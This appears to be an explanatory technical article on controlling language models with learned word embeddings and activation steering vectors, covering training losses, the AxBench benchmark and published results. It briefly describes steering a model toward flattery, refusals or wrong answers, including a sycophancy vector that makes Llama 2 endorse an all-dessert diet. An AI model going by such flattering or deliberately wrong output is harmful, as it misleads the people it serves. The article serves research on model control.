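# Learned Word Embeddings and Activation Steering Vectors as Ways to Control Concepts in Language Models

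## Where a language model can be changed to show or avoid a concept

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, using the text so far to compute the probability of every possible next piece. People who build or use these models often want to control some property of the output, for example to get shorter answers, less flattery or no risky advice. They usually do this with a written instruction (a prompt) or with fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the network's numerical parameters.

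Learned word embeddings and activation steering vectors are two less familiar ways to make a language model show or avoid a concept. A learned word is a new vocabulary item, also called a neologism, a concept token or a steering token. Researchers train the numbers that represent it and leave the rest of the model unchanged. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a program adds to the model's internal state while the model generates text. All four methods act on the same computation but at different points, which explains many of the differences between them.

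### From a question to the next word

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a type of neural network called a transformer. Before the network processes a request, software splits it into tokens, the words and word fragments in the model's fixed vocabulary. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) illustrates learned words with the request "How do I get promoted?" Its tokens might be "How", "do", "I", "get", "promoted" and "?", though the exact split varies from model to model.

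Every token in the vocabulary has an entry in the embedding table. This entry, called an embedding, is a vector, or list, of d numbers, where d is often several thousand. The model looks up the embedding of each token in the input, and the later layers compute with these vectors rather than with the spelling of the words. Learned words are possible because those layers will process any vector of the right length, including one that belongs to no existing word.

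Each embedding, together with information about the token's position, begins a running total at that position. Researchers call it the residual stream, a way of describing transformers that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream passes through dozens of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. Writing h for the vector at one position, and leaving out some rescaling steps:

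- after the attention block: h′ = h + Attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)
- after the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block: h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream at any layer as the original embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP blocks have added up to that point. Steering vectors depend on the fact that if an outside program adds one more vector partway through, the later layers receive it as another term in the sum.

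The MLP block works on each position separately. Attention is the part that moves information between positions, and it does so with three vectors that it computes from the stream by matrix multiplication. A library search is a fair comparison. The query corresponds to the search term, the key to the label on a book's spine, and the value to the contents of the book. For the position at hand, an attention head (one of many such units running in parallel) compares its query with the key of every position up to and including that one. The better the match, the larger the share of that position's value in the result:

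weight of position j = exp(q·kⱼ / √dₖ) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all available positions)

output = the sum over j of (weight of position j) × vⱼ

Here q is the query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value at position j, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. As an invented example, suppose only three positions matter for the final "?", with scaled match scores of 2 for "promoted", 1 for "get" and 0 for "I". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The head then adds a weighted sum of the three values, mostly the one from "promoted", to the stream at "?".

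In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. An instruction at the start of a request can therefore affect how the model processes everything after it, but one at the end cannot change how the model processed the words before it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. Changes made early in an answer can therefore last, because later positions attend to the altered ones. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) also points out that any word that comes out differently becomes part of the context for the rest of the answer.

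### Four points of entry

Control methods can change a language model's input text, its embedding table, its activations (the vectors it computes as it runs) or its weights (the trained numbers in its matrices). *SteerVLM* (2025) sorts earlier control methods in much the same way.

Prompting changes the text the model receives. For example, adding "Answer in one sentence" gives the model a few more tokens to process but leaves its weights and embeddings unchanged. Prompting requires only the ability to send text, so customers of a commercial service can do it.

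A learned word adds one entry to the embedding table, while all existing weights and embeddings stay frozen. A request can then include the new word, such as "~short" in "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer". Training the new embedding requires access to the model's weights, because the training procedure has to compute how small changes in the embedding would alter the output. Using the word afterwards only requires the ability to supply that embedding, since, as Hewitt and colleagues note, the computation from input to output does not change.

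Activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream at chosen layers and positions, without changing the weights or the embedding table. In the simplest case, this vector is the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it. The operator has to be able to modify activations while the model runs, which a text-only interface does not allow.

Fine-tuning changes the matrices that produce the queries, keys, values and MLP outputs, so it can affect how the model processes every later request, even if the request does not mention the concept. The architecture stays the same, and usually the vocabulary does too. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights and enough computing power to train them.

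Few experimenters retrain every weight in order to instil a single concept. Many use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which learns a small correction to a weight matrix and leaves the original in place. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the standard form:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

W₀ is the original matrix, B and A are matrices whose shared dimension r (the rank) is much smaller than the dimensions of W₀, and α sets the size of the correction. B usually starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that the developer can merge the correction into W₀ after training, so the model needs no more computation than before. LoRA still counts as a change to the weights, even though training leaves W₀ itself unchanged, because the model computes with the sum of W₀ and the correction.

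LoRA results are decent evidence of what full fine-tuning can achieve, but weaker evidence of how it changes the model internally. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that well-configured LoRA can match the performance of full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. But Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure.

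The methods also differ greatly in size. The counts below assume a model with d = 4,096 and, for the last two rows, a single square weight matrix without its bias term. The counts for steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes follow the formulas in *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

| Point of entry | Method | Numbers to set |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Prompt | none |
| Embedding table | One learned word | 4,096 |
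| Activations | Steering vector at one layer | 4,096 |
| Weights | LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 |
| Weights | Full update of the matrix | 16,777,216 |

Xu and colleagues treat the last three rows as versions of one operation, which adds a change to the activations. A basic steering vector adds the same change for every input, while LoRA adds BAh, which depends on the vector h that arrives at the layer. This flexibility is one benefit of LoRA's additional numbers.

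A learned word and a single-layer steering vector are equally small, but they enter the model differently. Zhu and Zhu observe that prompting adds token representations while steering modifies existing ones. By that division, a learned word belongs with prompting, because it takes up its own position and affects the rest of the text only through attention.

All four kinds of method end up changing the residual stream, so the labels describe only where control enters the model. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), for example, treats a prompt as an intervention on the activations of all later tokens, though one that depends in a complicated way on the weights and the surrounding text. The four labels also don't cover every method. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) intervenes on the logits, after the last layer.

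### What counts as a concept

Research on model internals uses the word "concept" broadly. Barez and colleagues define it as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, and they allow for concepts that have no natural human description. Comparing methods of control requires a narrower definition, so here a concept is a property of the model's output that someone can score. Eliciting a concept means raising that score, and suppressing it means lowering it.

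Hewitt and colleagues trained learned words for seven simple concepts. A program can score four of them by counting: long and short answers (number of words), single-sentence answers (number of sentences) and heavy use of the word "like" (its share of all words). For flattery, refusals and wrong answers, they had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each response from 1 to 10. Unlike the counts, which are exact, these ratings depend on how good the judge is, and a different judge might well give different numbers.

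The definition makes no assumption about what happens inside the model. Flattery in the output may or may not correspond to one identifiable thing in the activations. Barez and colleagues caution that even when a single direction in the residual stream turns a behaviour up or down, it may not be the model's only representation of that behaviour, or a complete one.

### Two ways of keeping score

Raw scores are hard to compare across concepts, since a drop of 200 words and a rise of three points on a flattery scale have no common unit. Gap closure gets round this by asking how far a method moves the model from its default behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples:

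gap closure = (method's score − default score) ÷ (training data's score − default score)

Suppose a model answers in 300 words by default, the training examples average 40 words, and a method shortens the model's answers to 66 words. The method has removed 234 of the 260 words that separate the default from the training examples, or (300 − 66)/(300 − 40) = 90%. The same formula works for a concept the method should increase, because both differences change sign.

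Gap closure can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. For short answers, Hewitt and colleagues report that the model averaged 787.1 words by default and 54.0 with a learned word, while the training examples averaged 90.1, which gives a gap closure of 105%. A figure above 100% means that the model went further than its examples, which is not always an improvement. When they asked the model for a "detailed" answer to get longer answers, it wrote slightly less than it did by default, for a gap closure of −6%.

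Gap closure also depends on the examples. The training data scores 8.5 out of 10 for flattery, so closing the whole gap means reaching 8.5, not 10. A more serious weakness is that gap closure measures only the concept. In the invented example, forty words of gibberish would close the gap completely.

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built to compare control methods, addresses that problem. Most of its concepts concern subject matter or wording, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment". They come from machine-written labels for patterns in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models, and Wu and colleagues concede that such labels often lean towards particular words and miss higher abstractions. For each response, a language model acting as judge gives three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

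- concept: how well the response incorporates the concept
- instruct: how closely the response relates to the instruction
- fluency: how natural the language is

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which also runs from 0 to 2:

overall = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruct + 1/fluency)

One low rating reduces a harmonic mean much more than it reduces an ordinary average. As a rating approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit, so the overall score also approaches zero, and a response with any rating of 0 gets 0 overall. Two of the benchmark's sample outputs show this effect on a question about natural selection, where the concept is positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. A prompted model compared evolution to an artist patiently chiselling a sculpture and received 1 for concept, 2 for instruct and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. A model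 steered with a trained vector produced incoherent text containing "good time" and "happy". Its ratings were 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.33, but its overall score is 0.

Wu and colleagues split the judgement into three because, when they asked the judge for one combined rating, it usually didn't reflect a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They included a fluency rating because, without one, a model could score well by producing disconnected fragments related to both the concept and the instruction.

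Published AxBench figures average the overall scores of many responses, and each overall score is the harmonic mean of that response's three ratings. If one response is rated 2, 2, 2 and another is rated 2, 2, 0, their overall scores are 2 and 0, and the average is 1. Averaging each rating first and then taking the harmonic mean would give 1.5. A middling figure can therefore come from a mix of very good answers and complete failures.

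Steering methods also get a tuning step that prompts do not. For each concept, the benchmark tries 14 steering strengths, picks the best on half of the test instructions and reports the score on the other half. Comparisons between papers need care because Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge, while Hewitt and colleagues gave the same judging instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instruct rating covers only whether a response is on topic, and the judge is explicitly told to disregard how informative it is, so a fluent, on-topic answer with wrong facts can still earn full marks.

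## Training a new input word

Learned words grew out of prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant described in 2021. In prompt tuning, a developer trains one or more vectors the same length as a word embedding and places them in front of every input to a frozen model. Textual inversion applies a similar idea to models that generate images from text. It trains the embedding of one new token until the token stands for something specific that the user wants in pictures, such as a particular dog.

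Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, proposed treating such an embedding as a word. They argued that people and language models have different concepts, and that new words would let each refer to the other's concepts. In practice, the main difference from prompt tuning is that the user decides when to include the word and what sentence to put it in. Hewitt, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, describes the method as both parameter-efficient fine-tuning and steering, and considers the two the same thing.

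Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tested the proposal in a small proof of concept on Gemma 2B, an open model from Google. To create a word for length, they took instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words" and replaced "Ensure" with a new token. They trained its embedding on pairs of answers from a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. In each pair, the preferred answer had been corrected repeatedly until it met the limit, and the other was Gemini's first attempt. On new requests, the ordinary instruction never produced an answer of the right length, but many more answers fell within the range when the new word replaced "Ensure". Some of the extra length was padding, such as a troubleshooting section in a sample tiramisu recipe that covered using too little or too much mascarpone.

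Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a diversity word to replace "Give" in requests of the form "Give me your kth response". The preferred answer in the training data was a fresh attempt by Gemini after it had seen its earlier ones, and the rejected answer was the attempt just before. They then had Gemma guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time, but Gemma nearly always picks 5 or 7, so it succeeds only about 20% of the time even with 100 tries. With the diversity word, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its success rate rose sharply. The guessing game is a toy problem, but the training data consisted of ordinary questions and answers, so the effect carried over to a new kind of task.

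Another word was trained on Gemma's ratings of its own answers. Gemma later gave "extremely [new word]" answers an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not [new word]" answers.

### The procedure step by step

The later and larger study by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, which introduced the "~short" example, turns this into a general procedure. The first step is to add a new token and its row in the embedding table. The label "~short" is only for human readers, since the model never receives its letters. In both studies, the model can receive the new word as input but cannot output it. Hewitt and colleagues enforce this by setting the word's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

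The new row usually starts as a copy of the embedding of an existing word unrelated to the concept. Hewitt and colleagues used "accurate" for their three words about length and "single" for the other four. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, used "general". An unrelated starting word makes it easier to attribute the final behaviour to training, but it may still affect what the new word means to the model. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of their word for heavy use of "like", the list included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which are much closer to the starting word "single" than to the trained behaviour.

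Each training example consists of a request x, a chosen response y_c that shows the concept and a rejected response y_r that doesn't. To build x, the researchers take an ordinary question and append a sentence containing the new word, such as "Give me a ~short answer." To get y_c, they replace that sentence with a plain instruction, in this case "Be as concise as possible," and give the request to a strong language model. No training example explains what "~short" means, so its embedding can only reflect the kind of answer that follows it.

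The choice of rejected responses also matters, because training compares the chosen responses with them. Hewitt and colleagues used the model's default responses, while Park and colleagues used responses that showed roughly the opposite of the concept. For their own "~short", the chosen responses were under 50 words and the rejected ones were 400 to 450 words.

Finally, the training software adjusts the new row to reduce a loss, a number measuring how far the model is from the desired behaviour. It calculates which small change to the row would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats this over many examples. Because the rest of the model is frozen, a request without the new word still gets the original output.

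Training fewer numbers does not shorten training proportionally, because the calculation still has to work backwards through every layer to reach the input. On Mistral 7B, a learned word had 4,096 trainable numbers and Park and colleagues' LoRA had 3,407,872, or 832 times as many. However, one pass through the "~short" data took 50 minutes for the word and 80 for LoRA.

### The likelihood loss and the preference loss

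The simplest loss uses only the chosen response:

likelihood loss = −log p(y_c | x)

Here p(y_c | x) is the probability that the model produces exactly the chosen response when given the request containing the new word. It is the product of the individual token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Minimising the loss makes every feature of the examples more likely, including their facts and punctuation as well as the concept.

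A preference loss also uses the rejected response. The best-known one is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, write it in terms of how much training has changed the probability of a response:

r(y) = β log [p(y | x) ÷ p₀(y | x)]

DPO loss = −log σ(r(y_c) − r(y_r))

The reference probability p₀ comes from the model before training, β is a scaling constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

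This leaves a loophole, because only the difference counts. As D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out, DPO can succeed while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided that the rejected response loses even more. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim ran into this in their early experiments. Both kinds of response lost probability and the model's text degenerated, presumably because the probability had moved to text that was in neither set. Their remedy was APO-up, a member of the family of "anchored" losses that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced. It adds a term for the chosen response alone:

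APO-up loss = −log σ(r(y_c) − r(y_r)) − log σ(r(y_c))

The extra term penalizes training that makes the chosen response less likely. As an invented example, suppose β = 0.2 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected response by 40. The first term is −log σ(0.2 × 30) = 0.002, close to its minimum of zero, even though the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely. The second term is −log σ(0.2 × −10) = 2.13. If the chosen response's log-probability had instead risen by 10 and the rejected response's had fallen by 20, the first term would be the same, but the second would be only 0.13.

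Anyone who looks up this loss will find conflicting formulas. Written out in full, the expression inside the first σ is:

β log [p(y_c | x) ÷ p(y_r | x)] − β log [p₀(y_c | x) ÷ p₀(y_r | x)]

Hewitt and colleagues and the earlier position paper print a plus sign between the two terms of the loss, while Park and colleagues print a minus. The minus is correct because it follows from the definition of DPO, and it matches the position paper's description of a likelihood ratio "relative to the original likelihood ratio". However, Park and colleagues misplace a bracket in the second term, which applies β to only one of the two log-probabilities. The correct loss is therefore Park and colleagues' first term minus Hewitt and colleagues' second term.

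If the sign was also wrong in the code, it would affect training, though less than one might fear. The reference part is constant during training, so the sign doesn't change the direction of the loss's effect, only how strongly each pair influences training. With the minus sign, every pair starts with an input of 0 to σ and has the same initial influence. Suppose the untrained model gives the chosen response a log-probability 50 higher than the rejected one, which can easily happen when the chosen response is much shorter and so has fewer token probabilities to multiply. With the plus sign and β = 0.2, the input starts at 0.2 × (50 + 50) = 20, so the first term is already close to zero and the pair contributes almost nothing to it. The papers alone don't show which version the code used, but a misprint is the simplest explanation.

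### Seven concepts on a four-billion-parameter model

Hewitt and colleagues tested the procedure on Gemma-3-4B-IT, an open model with about four billion parameters. They took 700 questions from LIMA, a collection of varied requests, and sampled three responses to each, for 2,100 training examples per concept. They tested each word on 100 other LIMA questions. The table shows the model's default score, the average score of the training examples and the gap closure under each loss.

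| Concept | Default | Training examples | APO-up | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text (words) | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 36% | 4% |
| Short text (words) | 787.1 | 90.1 | 105% | 103% |
| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 98% | 99% |
| Use of "like" (% of words) | 0.3 | 9.0 | 103% | 30% |
| Flattery (1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 65% |
| Refusal (1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% | 79% |
| Wrong answers (1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 110% |
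| Average | | | 92% | 70% |

With APO-up, six of the seven words bring the model within a few points of its training examples or slightly past them. The word for long text closes only 36% of the gap (37% in the study's comparison of losses), raising the average answer from 778 words to roughly 1,040, compared with 1,512 in the examples.

Hewitt and colleagues also tried a long written instruction to include exhaustive detail, digressions and an overwhelming amount of information, which Gemini had put together from Gemma's own descriptions of the new word. It closed only 39% of the gap. If neither the trained word nor this instruction gets much further, the main limit is probably this small model's tendency or ability to keep writing, rather than the embedding.

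APO-up averages 92% against 70% for the likelihood loss, and most of this difference comes from three concepts: "like", flattery and long text. The two losses are practically equal for short answers and single sentences, and the likelihood loss does slightly better for wrong answers. The large differences may be due to the fact that most words in an answer have little to do with the concept. Even in the examples for "like", 91% of the words are something else, and the likelihood loss counts all of them. APO-up, a preference loss, compares each example with a default answer to the same question, so whatever the two answers have in common counts for less.

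These figures cover concepts that are easy to state in English. Hewitt and colleagues also trained words for five AxBench concepts, drawing the examples from the benchmark's prompts.

### Keeping the embedding to a normal size

Neither loss limits the new embedding's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so it can drift far from that of ordinary words. Hewitt and colleagues observed that it sometimes grew unusually large, and they worried about how the model would handle such a word in general use. One reason for concern is that the residual stream starts from the embedding. If the embedding is ten times the usual length, whatever the layers add afterwards changes the stream proportionally less, so context might have less influence on how the model interprets the word.

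Their solution was to add a hinge penalty to the loss:

penalty = 0.1 × max(norm − 1, 0)

The penalty is zero up to a norm of 1 and rises linearly above that, reaching 0.2 at a norm of 3. Training can still lengthen the vector beyond 1, but only if doing so lowers the main loss by more than it raises the penalty.

There is little evidence that this helps. For five of the seven concepts, Hewitt and colleagues tested words trained on several phrasings of the request, and average gap closure on the standard phrasing rose from 94% to 106%. Nearly all of the increase came from "like", which rose from 62% to 116%. The other four concepts changed by six points or less.

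A fixed limit of 1 also makes little sense for models whose embeddings typically have a different norm. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, set the limit at the median norm of the model's existing vocabulary and penalise the square of any excess. In their pilot runs, removing the penalty made little difference to how well the model recognised the concept. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) fixes the norm and trains only the direction. It writes the embedding as e = m\* v, where m\* is a fixed value such as the vocabulary's average norm and v is the trained direction, with norm 1.

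### Definitions instead of examples

The same single row of a frozen model can be trained on quite different material. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) used only definitions. They had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations, the fluent but unfounded statements that language models sometimes produce, and replaced all 102 occurrences of the term with a new token. They then trained the token's embedding in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the ordinary next-token likelihood loss on the definitions, making 200 passes through the separate paragraphs and another 200 through all of them joined. They trained another word on eight definitions of recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence in corrected form without drawing attention to the mistake.

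Training uses many definitions to prevent memorisation. If the new token is followed by the same passage every time, its embedding can encode the text so completely that the model reproduces it word for word. When many different passages follow the token, no embedding lets the model predict all of them perfectly. Sastre and Rosá hypothesise that the best compromise is an embedding that captures the concept itself.

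This method conveys how people describe a concept and relies on the frozen model to connect that description with behaviour. Sastre and Rosá found that it works best when the model has already learned about the concept. They trained one word on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page invented article about an "Austral Tower" in Montevideo. With the Eiffel Tower word, the model answered factual questions correctly and completed analogies. With the Austral Tower word, it identified the subject as a famous tower associated with Uruguay but made up the builder, the dates and the height. In one sentence-completion test, it ranked Buenos Aires above Montevideo as the location.

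Sastre and Rosá conclude that a learned word points the model to a meaning but does not reliably store new facts. That fits the results, but the tower words were trained for only three passes through their articles, at a higher learning rate, while the other concepts had hundreds of passes. The memorisation results also show that a single embedding can store a lot of text. So the Austral Tower's missing facts may be partly due to the training, and they don't establish a hard limit on what one embedding can hold.

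### Copying the effect of a written instruction

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained words to replace instructions that already work. They run the same frozen model twice on each question. In one run, the "teacher", the question comes with an instruction such as "Answer in Spanish". In the other, the "student", it comes with only the new token. Training changes the token's embedding until the student's next-token probabilities match the teacher's. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for each position in the answer is:

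KL = the sum over all tokens v of P_teacher(v) × log [P_teacher(v) ÷ P_student(v)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Each answer supplies far more information than it does with the likelihood loss, because this loss compares the probabilities of the entire vocabulary at every step instead of considering only the token that comes next in the example.

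Radevski and colleagues increase that effect by dividing all logits by a "temperature" of 10 before computing the probabilities. If two tokens have logits of 10 and 0, the first would normally get more than 99.99% of the probability. At a temperature of 10 it gets 73%, so the student also has to match the teacher on the less likely options.

They used 50,000 questions for each behaviour and ten paraphrases of each instruction, so that the embedding wouldn't depend on one wording. They compared the two runs on answers generated by a larger Qwen model, but took the target probabilities from the frozen model itself. They started each new embedding at the average of the embeddings of the words in its instruction, rather than at the embedding of an unrelated word.

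This method trains the new word to copy the effect of a written instruction, so it is a poor choice when the instruction itself fails. On Gemma 2B, for example, the plain instruction about length never produced an answer in the required range. A word trained to copy that instruction would have failed too, but a length word trained on examples from a stronger model did much better.

### Questions about the concept

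In everyday language, someone who knows a word can use it to name things as well as follow requests that contain it. Training on "Give me a ~short answer" covers only the requests. Africa and Holmes wanted a word with a fuller meaning, because they planned to use it as the label in inoculation prompting (fine-tuning on unwanted behaviour under a label that asks for it, so that the behaviour appears less without the label). They started with about a thousand matched pairs of answers to the same request, one with the unwanted trait and one without, and turned them into questions:

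- naming: given an answer, name its distinctive behaviour (the correct reply is the new word if the trait is there, and a plain word if not)
- recognition: does this answer contain the trait, yes or no?
- comparison: which of two answers contains more of it?
- counterfactual: which of three changes would remove it?
- description: say in one sentence what the behaviour is

The mix also includes the usual direct requests. Some of the correct replies contain the new word, so the model has to be able to write it, and Africa and Holmes therefore train a row for it in the output matrix as well as in the embedding table. They initialize both rows from the word "thing". Starting from "dangerous" instead made it easier for ordinary English prompts to elicit the behaviour meant to be tied to the new word.

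They use the likelihood loss with the norm penalty and no preference term. They reason that the questions already contrast answers with and without the trait, and that most correct replies are a single word or option. This avoids the problem with "like", where the likelihood loss had to account for hundreds of irrelevant words.

The extra questions add something that requests alone don't. In pilot runs on two small Qwen models, words trained only through requests failed Africa and Holmes's recognition tests in 11 of 12 cases, whether the loss was APO-up or plain likelihood.

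## Adding a steering vector to the residual stream

Researchers can compute the simplest steering vectors directly from a model's activations on ordinary text, whereas training a learned word means searching for an embedding that produces the right behaviour.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition, which uses a single pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". It has four steps:

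1. Pad the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream where it enters a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position.
4. Multiply the result by a coefficient, add it to the first positions of the user's prompt at the same layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

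Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, and the steered model continued with a declaration of love. Turner and colleagues picked each example like this from three attempts, but they also tested steering systematically. Adding a vector made from "weddings" minus a blank prompt raised the share of GPT-2-XL's continuations containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer.

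A vector computed from a single pair of prompts includes every difference between them, not just the relevant one. Contrastive activation addition averages over many pairs instead. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), which later papers often cite under the name Rimsky, introduced the method. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, where A means yes and B means no. For a vector that represents willingness to accept correction, the prompt ending in A is the positive example. The researchers record the residual stream at the answer letter, subtract the negative example's activations from the positive example's, and average the differences over all the questions.

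Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancels out whatever the two prompts have in common, but not the difference between their answer letters. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separate according to whether the answer was A or B. Averaging over prompt pairs removes this difference only if the answer showing the behaviour is A about as often as B.

A user suggested eating only dessert for every meal. Adding twice the sycophancy vector to Llama 2 7B's activations produced a reply calling this a great idea, while subtracting twice the vector produced a reply that the model could not recommend such a diet.

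If the examples come in pairs, averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting the averages. The general method, difference in means, therefore has two formulas:

v = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it)

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at one position and α is the strength. Suppose activations had only two entries, with an average of (3, 1) on text with the concept and (1, 1) on text without it. Then v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). The table shows what this vector does to h = (1, 1).

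| α | h′ | Length of h′ | Angle between h′ and v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 45° |
| 0.5 | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 27° |
| 2 | (5, 1) | 5.10 | 11° |
| −1 | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | 135° |

At α = 0.5, the activation moves halfway to the average for examples with the concept, and at α = 1 it would move all the way. At α = 2 it moves twice as far, possibly to an activation unlike any the model produces on real text. A negative α moves it away from the concept. The second entry never changes because both sets of examples have the same average there.

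### Differences that come along by accident

The second entry stays unchanged only if the examples are well matched. If the texts with the concept were also longer, and the second entry reflected length, their average might be (3, 2). The vector would then be (2, 1), and adding it would also push the model towards longer answers.

The data used to compute AxBench's difference-in-means vectors have this imbalance. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the answers with the concept, but took the answers without it from the Gemma model they would steer, using separately chosen instructions. The vectors may therefore partly reflect differences in the two models' writing styles.

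Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much an accidental difference can affect steering vectors. For ten AxBench concepts, they sorted the instructions into five topic groups and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. They computed each vector as the concept's average minus the average over all classes of examples. With the skewed set, the vectors' cosine similarity to the overrepresented topic's direction reached 0.85, where 1 would mean the same direction, and their steering score fell by 46%.

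Their remedy keeps only the part of the vector that lies along directions in which activations vary more for the target concept than for the others. This cut the similarity to 0.07 and the loss in score to 12% without topic labels. Unlike a simple contrast, it requires examples of several other concepts.

### Vectors trained by gradient descent

Even a clean average describes only the activations that accompany a concept, which may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes training the vector to produce the desired output.

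The basic version trains a vector w on a frozen model, using the same likelihood loss as for a learned word:

loss = −log p(y_c | x, with h + w in place of h)

The vector has as many trainable numbers as a learned word, but it is added at a later layer, so backpropagation only has to run back to that layer instead of all the way to the input.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced along with AxBench, trains a single vector to detect the concept as well as steer towards it. During training, it does the following:

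- It scores each position by how far the activation points along w: aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w).
- It averages the k highest scores and adds w, multiplied by that average, to every position.
- It minimises the likelihood loss plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the remaining scores.

The penalty pushes w to respond at only a few positions, ideally those where the concept appears. After training, the operator chooses a strength α and adds αw, as with a difference-in-means vector.

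Preference losses can also train steering vectors. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* uses BiPO, an extension of DPO. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025) describes BiPO as multiplying the vector by a random number between −1 and 1 at each training step. When the number is negative, the chosen and rejected responses swap roles, so the vector is also trained to produce the opposite behaviour when subtracted.

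They object that DPO's reference probability holds the model close to its normal behaviour. A typical steering target, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, is something the original model would almost never do. Their own loss, RePS, drops the reference:

Δ = (β ÷ |y_c|) log p(y_c | x) − (1 ÷ |y_r|) log p(y_r | x)

loss = −log σ(Δ)

Here p is the probability under steering, y_r is the original response, and |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The weight β is the unsteered model's log-probability for the original response minus its log-probability for the steered response, with a minimum of 1. If those log-probabilities are −60 and −200, β is 140, so the less natural the steered response is, the more its likelihood counts. RePS adds a second term that favours the original response when the vector's direction is removed from the activations.

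Unlike a learned word, a steering vector has a separate strength setting, which training has to account for. Vectors that Wu and colleagues trained at a fixed strength of 1 scored close to zero on AxBench. RePS draws a different strength from a preset list at each training step. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train the strength α together with the direction. They analysed how training behaves in very wide models and concluded that α should start in proportion to √d and the vector's entries in proportion to 1/√d. With d = 4,096 and both constants of proportionality set to 1, α starts at 64 and the entries at around 1/64, so their products are around 1. The constants still need tuning, once for each model and layer rather than for every concept.

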